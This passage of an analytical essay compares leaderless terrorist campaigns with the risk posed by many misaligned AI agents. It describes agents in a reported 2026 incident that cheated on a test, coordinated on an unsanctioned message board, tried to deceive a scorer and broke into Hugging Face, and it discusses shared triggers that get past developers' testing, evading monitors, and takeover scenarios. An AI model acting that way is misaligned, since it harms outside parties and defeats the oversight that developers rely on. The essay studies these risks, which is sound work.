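Garfinkel's point about writings that outlast their authors also applies to weights. An operator who shuts down an instance leaves the weights intact, and whoever holds them can start another. Each new instance has the same fault, whereas a tract has to persuade each new reader. A developer with the only copy can withdraw the model, but nobody can be sure of recalling one that thousands of people have downloaded. The closest counterpart to news coverage would be reports of agents' actions that other agents read or that developers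 use to train later models.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

In *Infinite Potential* (2025), Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND describe how people with experience of government and policy responded to an imagined attack by AI agents. RAND ran the same two-hour exercise, Robot Insurgency, four times with different participants, beginning in spring 2025. The participants played members of the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts the rest. Only the fourth group consisted entirely of officials.

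The exercise had two turns. In the first, a huge cyberattack had disrupted machines and infrastructure across the United States and killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking control of factories. The agents did not communicate with the government, and their motives were unknown.

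The participants' preferred response depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war that called for a forceful response, including moves to forestall Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks. A government could hardly mobilise against China while seeking its close help, so a wrong guess could rule out the right response. The participants did find some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

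Many participants thought an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so widely. They also doubted that the government could shut down selected systems, since it did not know which were most vulnerable and would need the cooperation of the many companies that ran them. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telecommunications networks that officials would use to organise a response. In every run, participants wanted to counterattack but were unsure how.

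The designers built the agents' worldwide spread into the scenario, so the exercise provides no evidence about how likely such an event is. It does show that the participants felt they lacked the plans and tools they would need. However, it does not isolate the effect of having no leader. Smith and colleagues refer sometimes to "AI agents" and sometimes to "a rogue AI agent", and the participants would have faced their main difficulties, identifying the attacker and dealing with agents that were already everywhere, even if a single AI had been directing all the agents.

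## The view that a campaign without leaders is weak

On this view, a movement's turn to leaderless resistance is a sign that it has been defeated. Even Beam and Garfinkel, who both thought the strategy hard to stop, regarded it as the choice of movements with no better option. Kaplan (2022), in *No Longer Alone*, likewise writes that the radical right took up Beam's strategy "by necessity".

Leaderless resistance is not a bad method just because weak movements adopt it. Guerrillas also fight as they do because they are weak, and some have won. The more serious objection is that cutting the links between members keeps a movement weak. People who have no contact cannot pool their skills, time their actions together, hold what they gain or turn violence into a political result. Successful attacks by people who really were on their own would be the obvious evidence against this objection.

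### Organised attacks that looked leaderless

J. M. Berger, who studies extremist movements, reviewed the American far right's record for Defense One after a gunman attacked a Walmart in El Paso, Texas, in 2019. *The Strategy of Violent White Supremacy Is Evolving* (2019) argues that leaderless resistance had failed for decades and had received credit for attacks that somebody had directed. Timothy McVeigh hoped the Oklahoma City bombing would inspire a revolution, but the public reacted with loathing.

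Berger thought that online communities might have given the strategy a second chance. They have what he calls distributed leadership, in which influence is spread among many users rather than held by one or two prominent figures. This makes them harder to combat, but they can still be disrupted. The forum 8chan went offline after the El Paso attack, and earlier studies suggest that such communities may survive but shrink when they have to keep moving. Berger concluded that 27 years after Beam's essay, it was still too soon to know whether the attacks would ever amount to a resistance.

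His qualification barely supports the case for isolation. Forum users can reply to one another, so if forums revived the strategy, they did so partly by restoring the contact that Beam wanted to remove.

Fair Observer's *Lone Wolf Attacks Prove Louis Beam Was Right About “Leaderless Resistance”* (2019) reached the opposite conclusion because the FBI and other agencies could not identify the attackers in advance. The two conclusions are compatible, since an attacker who isn't identified in advance may still achieve nothing for his cause.

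The historian Kathleen Belew goes further than Berger. *The White Power Movement at War on Democracy* (Belew, 2021) describes a single movement of Klansmen, neo-Nazis, skinheads and militia members, which declared war on the federal government in 1983 and adopted leaderless resistance largely to foil informers and prosecutors. Even so, one cell, the Order, robbed armoured cars of millions of dollars to distribute to cells around the country. The movement had computer message boards from 1984, and activists moved between groups or belonged to several at once. In an interview with Wiener, *The White Power Movement From Reagan to Trump*, Belew adds that marriages sealed alliances between groups. She puts the committed core at 10,000 to 25,000 people, with another 150,000 who went to rallies, bought the newspapers and sent money.

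According to Belew, the leaderless label hid all this. After Beam's acquittal at the sedition trial, the authorities decided to investigate such crimes only as individual acts. Most people now remember the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people, as the work of a lone wolf or a few rogue individuals.

If the movement's money and contacts made its attacks possible, the attacks are weak evidence of what isolated people can do. They do suggest an advantage in *looking* leaderless. If the police investigate a movement's crimes one at a time, the movement gets some of the security of isolation while keeping the benefits of organisation.

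Belew also claims that "There are no lone wolves", which is more than her evidence supports. Wiener asked her about Dylann Roof, who murdered Black worshippers at a church in Charleston and was not known to belong to any organisation. She agreed that he had no real-life connections with other activists, but pointed to a photograph of him wearing the flag of Rhodesia, a white-ruled state that ended before he was born and means a great deal to the movement. The flag is good evidence of where Roof got his ideas, but not that anyone gave him orders, money or training, and without those he was a lone actor in the usual sense. In *A Planet-Wide Race War*, Burke (2025) also writes of "supposed" lone wolves, and observes that far-right attackers study each other's manifestos and claim to belong to one global movement. Beam would have expected the same of people who had never met. Belew's argument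 is therefore much stronger for the 1980s, when money changed hands, than for attackers like Roof.

### Sageman, Hoffman and al-Qaeda

Researchers on al-Qaeda had a similar dispute in 2008. Marc Sageman, a psychiatrist and former CIA officer, argued in his book *Leaderless Jihad* that the main threat to the West now came from "bunches of guys", groups of friends who became radical together and planned attacks without direction from al-Qaeda. Bruce Hoffman, a terrorism scholar at Georgetown University, criticized the book in *Foreign Affairs*, arguing that al-Qaeda had rebuilt itself along Pakistan's border with Afghanistan and was directing attacks again.

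Government money depended on whether the threat came mainly from small local groups or from a central organisation abroad. Sciolino and Schmitt (2008) explain in *A Not Very Private Feud Over Terrorism* that the first is mainly a job for the police and the FBI, and the second for the CIA and the armed forces. They quote Peter Bergen, an analyst who sided with Hoffman: "Leaderless things don't produce big outcomes."

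Sageman replied that Hoffman had misrepresented him. He said he had not dismissed al-Qaeda's leaders, who were still plotting although security measures had contained them. He considered the new groups the main threat but not the only one, and cited trial transcripts from eight countries as evidence that they existed. Hoffman answered that the book's first paragraph describes a shift from al-Qaeda masterminds to informal local groups. He thought this view had been reasonable a few years earlier, before evidence emerged that al-Qaeda's leaders had directed the London bombings of July 2005 and a plot to bomb transatlantic airliners, foiled in August 2006. He also complained that Sageman had not published the list of people he had studied, though he had done so for an earlier book. The omission disappointed Arndt too, an American air force officer who found the book valuable.

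Sageman and Hoffman disagreed less than they seemed to. Jihadica's *Smackdown! Sageman vs. Hoffman* points out that both accepted that some groups formed without any operational connection to al-Qaeda, and believed its leadership was still functioning in Pakistan. They differed over how strong the leadership was and how it related to the people who fought in its name.

Later evidence favoured Hoffman on the largest attacks. Several Spanish officials first linked al-Qaeda to the Madrid train bombings of 2004, which killed 191 people. Investigators then found signs that the bombers had motivated, trained and financed themselves, and Madrid became the standard example of an independent cell. *The Madrid Bombings and Global Jihadism* (2011) reports new evidence connecting some of the most notorious bombers with al-Qaeda's senior leadership. An analysis from the Elcano Royal Institute names Amer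 Azizi as one of the senior figures involved. It also reports that senior operatives in Pakistan supported both the London bombings and the airliner plot, and that very few serious attacks on the West were purely home-grown. *Al-Qaeda's continued core strategy and disquieting leader-led trajectory* (Hoffman and Reinares, 2013) describes an organisation that had survived arguably the greatest international onslaught ever directed at a terrorist group.

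A link between an attacker and a leader does not show how much the leader contributed. The law professor Samuel Rascoff told Sciolino and Schmitt that the London bombings required both one bomber's travel to Pakistan and his radicalisation in northern England. Still, the Madrid case suggests that early accounts will tend to overstate how many attacks are leaderless, because investigators can discover a hidden contact years later but can hardly ever prove that there was none.

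Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones (2008), in *Assessing the Dangers of Illicit Networks*, agreed with Sageman that al-Qaeda had become much more dispersed, but thought that this had made it weaker. Its most successful operations, the 1998 bombings of two American embassies in East Africa and the attacks of September 2001, came when it had a hierarchy whose top tier managed them closely. After it lost its base in Afghanistan, nearly all the attacks were on less protected targets, and local groups seemed to have started them with little help. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones counted Madrid and London among these local efforts. If the later evidence is right, the worst attacks of the dispersed period also had help from al-Qaeda's central leaders. That would mean Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones underestimated those leaders, but it would strengthen their general point.

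It is hard to tell how much the loss of its hierarchy contributed to al-Qaeda's decline, however, because the group lost its territory and training camps at the same time, while many governments were hunting its members. Having a hierarchy also did not guarantee good strategy. The 2001 attacks led to the destruction of the camps, and the leaders appear to have made little effort to prepare for that.

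### What goes wrong without a central authority

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones disputed the belief, associated with Arquilla and Ronfeldt, that networks have the advantage over states. They looked at well-known networks of terrorists, insurgents and criminals, reasoning that if networks have great strengths, these should be visible in famous cases.

In October 1970 a cell of the Quebec Liberation Front kidnapped a British diplomat. A second cell, which apparently knew little of the first cell's strategy, kidnapped Pierre Laporte, Quebec's labour minister. The first cell announced that the Front would release both men if the authorities met two of its demands. The second insisted on all of them, and Laporte was killed. The Front lost its popular support. The cells shared a cause but had no reliable way to agree on a plan, and nobody could decide for both.

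The German anarchists of the 1880s could not correct a mistake they had recognised. The Berlin police had thoroughly infiltrated them and kept arresting the couriers who smuggled in their banned newspaper. Viktor Dave, an anarchist in London, proposed leaving the smuggling to a small, trusted group, but rival leaders on the continent thought a single distribution centre would be more vulnerable. Nobody had the authority to decide, so nothing changed and the arrests continued.

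Skills are also harder to pass on. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones argue that written instructions are often too imprecise to replace an expert teacher, which is why several of the most successful militant organisations ran training camps. Political strategy is harder to coordinate too. In Algeria in the 1990s, the exiled leaders of the Islamic Salvation Front avoided endorsing violence to keep foreign support, while leaders at home refused to reject it. Their statements contradicted each other, no one controlled all the armed groups, and the whole movement lost support because of the violence of some.

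Members of these networks had at least some contact with each other, so the findings do not fully apply to people who have none. Some of the problems would disappear. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones describe Montreal drug traffickers who took reckless risks to restore their standing with their partners after police seized their shipments, and Palestinian factions that fought each other for control. An isolated actor has no partners to impress and no rivals within the group. But he would find it harder than the Quebec cells did to agree on demands, and harder than the anarchists did to learn from another member's arrest. The case against leaderless resistance is therefore strongest where success depends on timing, teaching or a common political position.

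### An AI agent acting alone

None of these writers was considering AI, but their argument applies to it fairly directly. An agent that acts alone must rely on what it can reach itself. A misaligned agent that manages a company's orders and payments may be able to do that company a good deal of harm. But if its plan also requires access to a computer system elsewhere, it must gain that access itself, even if another instance of the same model already has it. Lack of skill is less of an obstacle than it is for militants, because the instances share their training.

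Failed attempts in a leaderless campaign also alert the developer. Suppose that each of the two hundred faulty agents has a 1 per cent chance of causing serious harm if it tries. If they all try at once, the chance that at least one succeeds is again about 87 per cent. If they try one after another, and the developer notices half the failures and withdraws the model as soon as it notices one, the chance that any agent succeeds is only about 2 per cent. Agents that cannot communicate have no direct way to agree on when to act, although a shared trigger might lead them to act at the same time. The 2 per cent figure also depends on the developer recognising a failed attempt as an attempt to cause harm and controlling every copy of the model.

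Belew's history suggests how this protection could fail. Developers can learn from failed attempts only if somebody compares them. If two hundred companies each treat a failed attempt as a fault in their own system, nobody may notice that the attempts have a common source or that the agents have been in contact.

Lasting control over people or institutions would be harder still for isolated agents. The people under attack would cut off computers, change access rights and repair the damage. To keep control, perhaps for months, the agents would have to divide the work, replace agents that had been shut down and agree on what they wanted. Without communication, they could make demands that undercut each other, as the Quebec cells did. The factory seizures in RAND's exercise would be hard to sustain without a shared command or a great deal of unsanctioned coordination. A single AI so capable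 that it needed no partners would be an exception, but its threat would not come from a leaderless campaign.

### Causing damage and gaining control

The main reply to these arguments is that destroying something takes less coordination than ruling it. In October 1981 a loose coalition of Egyptian militants assassinated President Anwar al-Sadat, even though, as Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones recount, the groups disagreed about whether to strike at all and some local leaders heard of the plot only hours beforehand. But the uprising meant to follow lasted a few days, the police arrested more than 300 members, and the coalition broke into rival groups.

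A far-right attacker may count on other people to achieve what the attack alone cannot. Belew explains that white power activists see killing as a way to awaken other white people, who will then fight a race war. The Oklahoma City bombing caused enormous damage, but the uprising never came, which is why Belew can call it the movement's greatest success while Berger presents it as a setback. An essay from the Hoover Institution argues more generally that a group cannot use terrorism to establish authority or institutions of government.

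A leaderless campaign can fail to achieve its goals and still produce violence. In *Ideological Leaderless Resistance in the Digital Age*, Ware (2022) discusses attackers who now build their own beliefs from several extremist traditions they find online. He doubts that this will bring the far right long-term success, but thinks it may lead to more violence by individuals who have little in common and no sustained strategy. In 2019, a lone gunman killed 51 people in Christchurch but did not bring about the war he imagined, or make it more likely.

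The same gap appears in the example of the two hundred agents. If each has an independent 1 per cent chance of success and they all try at once, at least one will probably succeed. If gaining control required at least ten of them to succeed together, the chance would be about 1 in 25,000. The argument from weakness is therefore much stronger against the risk of a takeover by isolated agents than against the risk of damage by one of them.

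Those figures assume that the agents succeed or fail independently, and correlated behaviour could change them a great deal. In the extreme case, where all two hundred succeed or all fail for the same reason, the chance of at least one success falls to 1 per cent, but the chance of at least ten rises to 1 per cent, about 250 times what it was. The agents would still have to keep what they had gained.

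Damage can also lead to much larger events because of how others react to it. Participants in RAND's exercise who blamed China for the cyberattack treated it as an act of war. A few agents with no common plan could in principle provoke that kind of mistake, and governments would then organise the escalation themselves.

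## The view that separate AIs are unlike isolated people

The arguments that leaderless campaigns are hard to stop and that they are weak both draw on human cases, which may be a poor guide to AIs. Instances of one model share the same weights, so a thousand of them with no contact may behave more like one militant who faces the same choice a thousand times than like a thousand different militants.

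### Many copies of a few models

Human brains develop separately, from genes and cultures that vary from person to person, whereas a developer can copy a model exactly. Training a leading model is very expensive but each further copy is cheap to run, so developers have a good financial reason to train a few capable models and use them for almost everything. Companies may adapt a model to particular kinds of work, but every adapted version starts from the same weights and may keep the same faults.

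The number of copies could be very large. Suppose that a future model with roughly human abilities takes 10³⁰ arithmetical operations to train and 10¹⁴ operations a second to run. The number of operations used to train it would be enough to run it for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running 300 million copies for one year. That is more than a hundred times the number of people in the US armed forces and their reserves. Both inputs are guesses about a model that does not exist, and either could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. A figure a thousand times smaller would still mean hundreds of thousands of copies.

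Large conspiracies among people are fragile because any member may talk. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people, and each has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of telling the authorities. The chance that nobody does is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. Now suppose the plot is carried out by 1,000 instances of three models, and whether an instance talks depends only on which model it is. If each model has the same independent 0.5 per cent chance of talking, the chance that no instance talks is 0.995³, or about 98.5 per cent. Three parties can also reach an agreement more easily than a thousand can.

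The second calculation's assumption that instances of one model always decide alike is too strong. Instances work on different tasks with different information, and most systems choose each word partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question differently. If each instance also had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of reporting the others, the 98.5 per cent figure would fall to about 36 per cent.

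AIs can also share a disposition without sharing an interest. Suppose training has left a model inclined to get its task marked as a success by any means. Every instance has that inclination, but each has its own task, so it may have no more reason to help the others than one student tempted to cheat has to help another who is sitting a different exam.

### Turning without a plan

An AI could turn against its operators without having planned to. But researchers who worry about misaligned AI have often looked for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate, much as police who infiltrate a movement look for people with a plan.

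This might happen through longer reflection. Someone busy with a career and a family may not question either until they have a few free weeks, and then decide to give up both. A model might likewise reason about its aims for much longer in use than it did in any test, and conclude that obedience does not serve them. A model might also meet a situation unlike anything in its training and respond in a way nobody could have predicted, even with full knowledge of what it had "thought" until then.

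A new conclusion or an unfamiliar situation could affect many instances at once. An instance that reached a new conclusion might pass it on to others. A major news event could put all of them in the same unfamiliar situation on the same day, and an informer among them would have had nothing to report the day before.

This argument shows only that such a turn is possible. People's midlife crises are weak evidence about AI models, and longer reflection might just as well make a model more cautious. But the argument does show that testing is limited, because developers cannot test a model in every situation it will meet or let it reason for as long as its users will.

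### A thousand agents and one trigger

Suppose that 1,000 agents each have a 0.1 per cent chance of acting against their operators in any given week. If the agents are independent, the chance that at least one acts that week is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 per cent, and the average number that act is one. The chance that ten or more act in the same week is about one in nine million, and the chance that a hundred do is negligible.

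Suppose instead that the agents act only after a particular event, which has a 1 in 300 chance of happening in any week, and that each agent then acts with a probability of 30 per cent. Each agent's weekly chance of acting is 0.3/300, which is still 0.1 per cent, and the average number that act each week is still one. But in 299 weeks out of 300, no agent acts. In the other week about 300 do, almost certainly between 250 and 350.

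| | Independent agents | Agents with a shared trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent's chance of acting in a week | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Average number that act in a week | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that any act in a week | 63% | 0.3% |
| Chance that 100 or more act in a week | Practically zero | 0.3% |
| Chance of a whole year with no incident | Practically zero | 84% |

A developer could easily misread the quiet year's 52,000 agent-weeks of good behaviour as 52,000 independent trials. A standard rule of thumb (divide three by the number of trials) would then give 95 per cent confidence that each agent's weekly chance of misbehaving was below 0.006 per cent. The true chance is about 17 times higher. The triggering event had only 52 opportunities to occur, so the year provides only 52 trials.

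Correlation therefore removes the protection a developer gets from isolated failures, since there may be none before hundreds of agents act on the same day. It also weakens the argument that isolated agents could never act in large numbers at once. The agents would still struggle to divide up the work and keep whatever they gained.

These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how often such triggers occur. The example also assumes the event reaches every agent at the same moment, as a news story might. If the trigger is an unusual kind of document that agents find on different days, the first few will act before the rest, and the developer may have time to withdraw the model.

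Correlation can also help the developer. If testers guess the trigger correctly and put ten instances in that situation, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one will act. With ten independent agents, the chance would be only 1 per cent.

### Why AIs might not join forces

AIs that turn against humans on the same day may still not work together, particularly if they come from different models. Two AIs that each want as much as possible for their own aims are allies only until they win, and even a small difference between those aims could divide them. They would also need a way to establish trust. One AI could in principle inspect another's weights, but with present knowledge this would be rather like two people exchanging brain scans to decide whether to trust each other. Similar origins do not guarantee cooperation either, as human wars show.

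Even instances of closely related models can come into conflict if they have different instructions. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an experiment in which Anthropic put several Claude agents to work on the same code and told them to convert it to different programming languages. The agents tried to shut each other down, and some escalated to sabotage. Their common training had made them similarly persistent in finishing their tasks, and this persistence led to the conflict.

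AIs might also do better by compromising with people. If no single AI can overpower all the others, trying to seize power is risky, and an AI that can become rich lawfully has little need to try. Stable property law would protect each AI from the rest, and AIs that broke the law to rob people would weaken that protection for themselves. Societies do not confiscate the savings of everyone over eighty, partly because younger people would worry that the same would later happen to them. An AI might reason the same way, knowing that newer models will eventually make it obsolete.

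This case for compromise is strongest while people still have something to offer or can help enforce the law. If they lose both, AIs could keep the law among themselves and exclude people from it. Rivalry among AIs would not necessarily save people either. Cortés in Mexico and Pizarro in Peru each had to fight rival Spaniards before their conquests were complete, yet both conquests succeeded. But those rivals led organised forces, so the example is much stronger evidence of danger from competing factions of AIs than from unconnected agents.

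### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents belonging to OpenAI took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited outside researchers to investigate, and they published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of agents’ actions and reasoning.

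The agents were taking a cybersecurity test. From 7 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of them, each with its own task and meant to have no contact with the others. The test's designers estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs were impossible to break into by the permitted route. Agents with impossible tasks began to look for ways to cheat, and some noticed traces of other agents in a software system that they all used. On the evening of 8 July, one of them left a message there asking for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the system as a message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 had taken part, posting over 70,000 messages and files.

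The agents quickly worked out how to produce the answers they needed. But they had read a published paper about the test and concluded that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained each answer and reject any that came from cheating. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could simply have submitted their answers and passed. Instead they spent days trying to deceive the scorer they expected.

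They turned to Hugging Face hoping to find information about this scorer. One agent gained access to accounts there on 10 July and went much further early the next morning, and others joined after reading about its success. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours took part. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, and the investigators did not discover why. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

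Greenblatt's (2026) shorter summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, gives the agents' reasons for joining. The most common was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. Other agents wanted solutions to their own tasks, or access and equipment that the group could share. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their instructions, but they only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. They were misaligned in that they pursued an aim OpenAI had not intended, but the records show no sign that they wanted to escape human control for its own sake.

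The agents helped one another despite their separate interests. Some risked failing their own tasks in experiments that could benefit only the rest. Others looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets and pressed them to volunteer. Agents may have volunteered partly because the sacrifice looked small, since many of them believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents were generally inclined to help "peers", and a researcher mentioned that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases.

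### When the agents stopped being uncoordinated

Before the first messages, the agents' behaviour was correlated. Those with impossible tasks turned separately to the same shared system, and their similar training and difficulties are enough to explain why. The paper about the test acted as a one-way link, like a tract, because many agents drew the same mistaken conclusion from it. About 95 per cent of the participants came from an internal research model, and most or all of the rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released.

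The agents continued to act alike after they made contact. The agent that started the main message board did not know that others had set up a smaller one about five hours earlier. Two agents later had the same idea for organising the board's mail, apparently without copying each other. Agents also understood very terse messages at once, and Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because the sender and the reader were versions of the same or similar AIs. This evidence supports Beam's claim that like-minded actors need no orders better than anything in his own essay does.

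Unsanctioned coordination began on 8 July, when agents started to answer one another. A form of command emerged about ten hours after the main board opened, when an agent with a large remaining budget took over the work of the board's founder and began assigning jobs to others. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents they picked at random, nine had received work that came from it, directly or through intermediaries. Agents sent results back to the board, so this was the two-way vertical link that Garfinkel's definition of leaderless resistance excludes.

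However, nobody was in charge of the whole group. Most assignments came from other agents, and different coordinators became prominent during the attack on Hugging Face. Agents could veto a plan or tell others to hold off, but they did not always follow these rules, and one allowed only about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead. The group was a network with several informal leaders, much closer to the Seattle protesters than to Beam's isolated cells. Amoss had expected a leaderless movement to produce leaders in time, and this group did so in less than a day.

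The agents had been working together for more than a day when the attack began, so it does not show what agents can do without contact. It suggests that agents may not stay isolated for long if their operators leave them any means of finding each other. Militants cut their links because contact is dangerous, whereas these agents started with no links and reacted with excitement when they found some. They also left a written record from which the investigators could trace almost every message to its sender.

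It is less clear how much the agents gained from working together. Wijk and colleagues think the group did things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have done, even with a very long time. But they ran no experiment to check this, and the agents did not find a general way to deceive the scorer during the period investigated. Anderson cites results from Anthropic in which coordinated agents found about as many software vulnerabilities as agents working separately with the same amount of computation. He expects coordination to help more in real attacks, where acting in parallel gives defenders less time to respond.

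Several of these findings depend on data that nobody outside OpenAI can check. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, agreed its questions with the investigators and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators state that the report mentions any removal that was important to their conclusions. Events before and after those dates were largely outside their remit. At the Black Hat security conference in August, OpenAI disclosed that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May.

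### Spread from agent to agent and through shared surroundings

Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, published his analysis on 26 August, the same day as the investigators' report, and based it mainly on OpenAI's conference talk. He argues that classic accounts of AI danger focus on a model that pursues one hidden aim in every situation. The July agents' aim depended on their situation, which was dangerous because agents in the same situation went wrong together. He calls the risk a "sudden turn" by a large group and describes two ways it could happen.

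Misaligned ideas or behaviour can spread from one agent to another. In the talk, OpenAI showed the reasoning of an agent that decided to continue the attack partly because of "peers doing it". Many agents may also work in the same environment, such as a developer's main code repository or a popular website, and something there may lead each of them to misbehave. This second route, which is the shared trigger in the arithmetic above, requires no contact between the agents.

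Anderson draws cautious conclusions from the attack. Agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that found it may have been unusually easy to persuade. This could also explain why he knew of none that tried to report or stop the group, although at least one agent refused to join because it judged the activity malicious. He cites research that found that it is currently easy to stop misaligned ideas from spreading between agents. He notes that OpenAI had deliberately switched off monitoring for these tests and was using models less inclined to refuse cybersecurity requests. He considers correlated failures less risky than agents that scheme together.

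The investigators' figures support his caution about who found the board. If OpenAI started at least 20,000 agents, no more than about 6 per cent of them joined the board. Many of the others presumably had tasks they could complete, came from other models or never noticed the traces. Almost all the agents on the board joined the attack. Similar weights alone were therefore not enough to produce mass action, but they were nearly enough when the agents also had the same frustration and saw the same messages.

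The attack also came with warnings, an encouraging difference from the arithmetic. Besides the message boards in training, the agents' heavy use of the shared system caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI investigated and replaced the system on 6 July, which erased an earlier message board. According to Anderson, OpenAI had not detected that board, and the agents later set up another. Correlation had not hidden the problem, but nobody had yet understood what the earlier signs meant, much as the authorities in Belew's history failed to connect separate crimes.

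Anderson recommends always monitoring an agent with a different model, ideally from a different family, since a trigger that affects one instance could affect a monitor with the same weights. Wijk and colleagues' investigation produced far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on instances of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although other instances of that model had joined the attack. They caught no instance lying, but could not rule it out. They also found that the model tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and in one case its summary did not make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive.

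He also predicts that groups of rogue agents will tend to have more ambitious aims than single agents. An agent can often achieve a modest aim alone, but one with an ambitious aim is more likely to get stuck and look for help. He acknowledges that the evidence is mixed, since the July agents sought each other out when they were stuck, but the group never moved on from trying to pass its test. If he is right, the most ambitious agents would also be the least likely to remain leaderless.

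### Where comparisons with human attackers fail

Less than three weeks before the attack, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues examined in *Signals in the Noise* (2026) whether investigators could use publicly available information to detect AIs outside human control. They interviewed 14 practitioners from fields such as cybersecurity, human rights investigation and AI safety. They also tried out the Diamond Model, which security analysts use to describe an attack in terms of its adversary, capabilities, infrastructure and victims. The model was designed for human adversaries, and they recorded where it failed.

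Analysts usually work out what human attackers want from their ideology, finances or political allegiance. One interviewee said that even for a newly discovered group with Russian backing, analysts can draw on decades of literature about what such groups do. They would have no such literature for an escaped AI, and the interviewee found the comparison with human attackers "more restrictive than helpful". Analysts also map an attacker's associates and communications, but Bollinger and colleagues thought that an AI agent would have neither. They added that AIs can act faster than people can investigate, and that investigators would have to determine what kind of actor was behind an attack, not just which person. The same pattern of activity might come from a misaligned AI, a human intruder using an AI, or a system working normally in unusual conditions.

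Other interviewees were less sceptical. One found the comparison imperfect but useful, provided that analysts state which assumptions they are borrowing. Bollinger and colleagues point out that when a company or ministry chooses to install an AI, the AI's purpose, access and supervisors are known, so investigators can study it much as they would an employee suspected of betraying the organisation. Even an escaped AI has a history, because some developer trained it. Bollinger and colleagues describe their framework as exploratory, and they had no confirmed case to test it on.

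The July attack supports some of these points better than others. Speed was a problem, since hundreds of agents changed course within hours of one agent's discovery. But the agents did have associates and communications, with names, roles and a chain of assignments, and the network analysis that Garfinkel expected to fail against isolated militants worked very well on them. OpenAI could also learn their motive from the records it had kept of their reasoning. An analyst at Hugging Face without access to those records would have seen a large, organised intrusion and had little reason to guess that the intruders were trying to pass a test.

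## What people and AI agents have achieved alone

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had partners, so the attack cannot show how much an agent can achieve alone. Researchers know far more about people, because they have compared lone attackers with organised ones for years. Some studies find that lone actors kill fewer people than groups do and others find that they kill more, largely because the studies count different attacks.

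### Fifteen countries over four decades

*Understanding Lone Wolf Terrorism* (Spaaij, 2012) identifies 88 lone attackers who carried out at least 198 attacks in 15 countries between 1968 and 2010. That total includes failed attempts, according to a Times Higher Education review of the book. The Global Terrorism Database, a large public record of attacks, lists 11,235 incidents in the same countries and years, so lone actors carried out about 1.8 per cent of them.

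The share was higher in the United States, where lone actors carried out 113 of 2,235 attacks, or 5 per cent. Spaaij thinks this is partly because leaderless resistance was popular among American right-wing extremists and anti-abortion activists. The share may also have been higher because the authorities had broken up organised groups.

Lone attacks killed an average of 0.62 people, compared with about 1.6 for all terrorist attacks in the 15 countries. A lone actor has none of the size, allies or control of territory that help an organisation kill more people. Many would-be attackers also lack the ability to do what they intend. Spaaij also cites the sociologist Randall Collins, who argues that violence is difficult because it goes against the habits of ordinary social life. Members of a group help each other overcome their tension and fear, but a lone attacker has no such help.

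Like a person acting alone, an isolated AI agent lacks an organisation and allies, but there is no obvious reason to think it needs courage. The presence of other agents may still affect an agent in other ways, as it did during the attack on Hugging Face.

A few people account for much of the violence in Spaaij's figures. Five individuals carried out 89 of the 198 attacks, and the other 83 averaged 1.3 each. The five deadliest attackers killed 54 of the 123 people who died, about 44 per cent, while the rest killed fewer than one person each on average.

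### One attack can change the average

On 22 July 2011, just after the period Spaaij's data cover, Anders Breivik killed 77 people in Norway. The deadliest lone actor in the data had killed 18, over several years. Breivik killed more than 60 per cent as many people in one day as all 88 attackers in the data had killed in four decades. *Lone-Actor terrorism in Europe* (Craciunas and Muro, 2025) classes his attack among the complex and carefully planned ones, which it describes as infrequent.

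Craciunas and Muro examined 56 attacks by 46 lone actors in Europe between 2001 and 2021, including some failed plots. Most killed few people or none, but the 2016 attack in Nice killed 86. They chose cases that the press had covered and in which the attacker fairly clearly had no organisation behind him, so they probably left out many minor attacks.

If Spaaij's data included Norway as one more attack, the average would rise from 0.62 deaths to about 1.0, which is still below the average for all attacks, as War on the Rocks pointed out. Spaaij's definition of a lone actor also excluded the Oklahoma City bombing, because Timothy McVeigh had an accomplice who played a considerable part in the preparations. Adding that attack instead of Norway would raise the average to about 1.5. Adding both would raise it to 1.8, which is above the average for all attacks.

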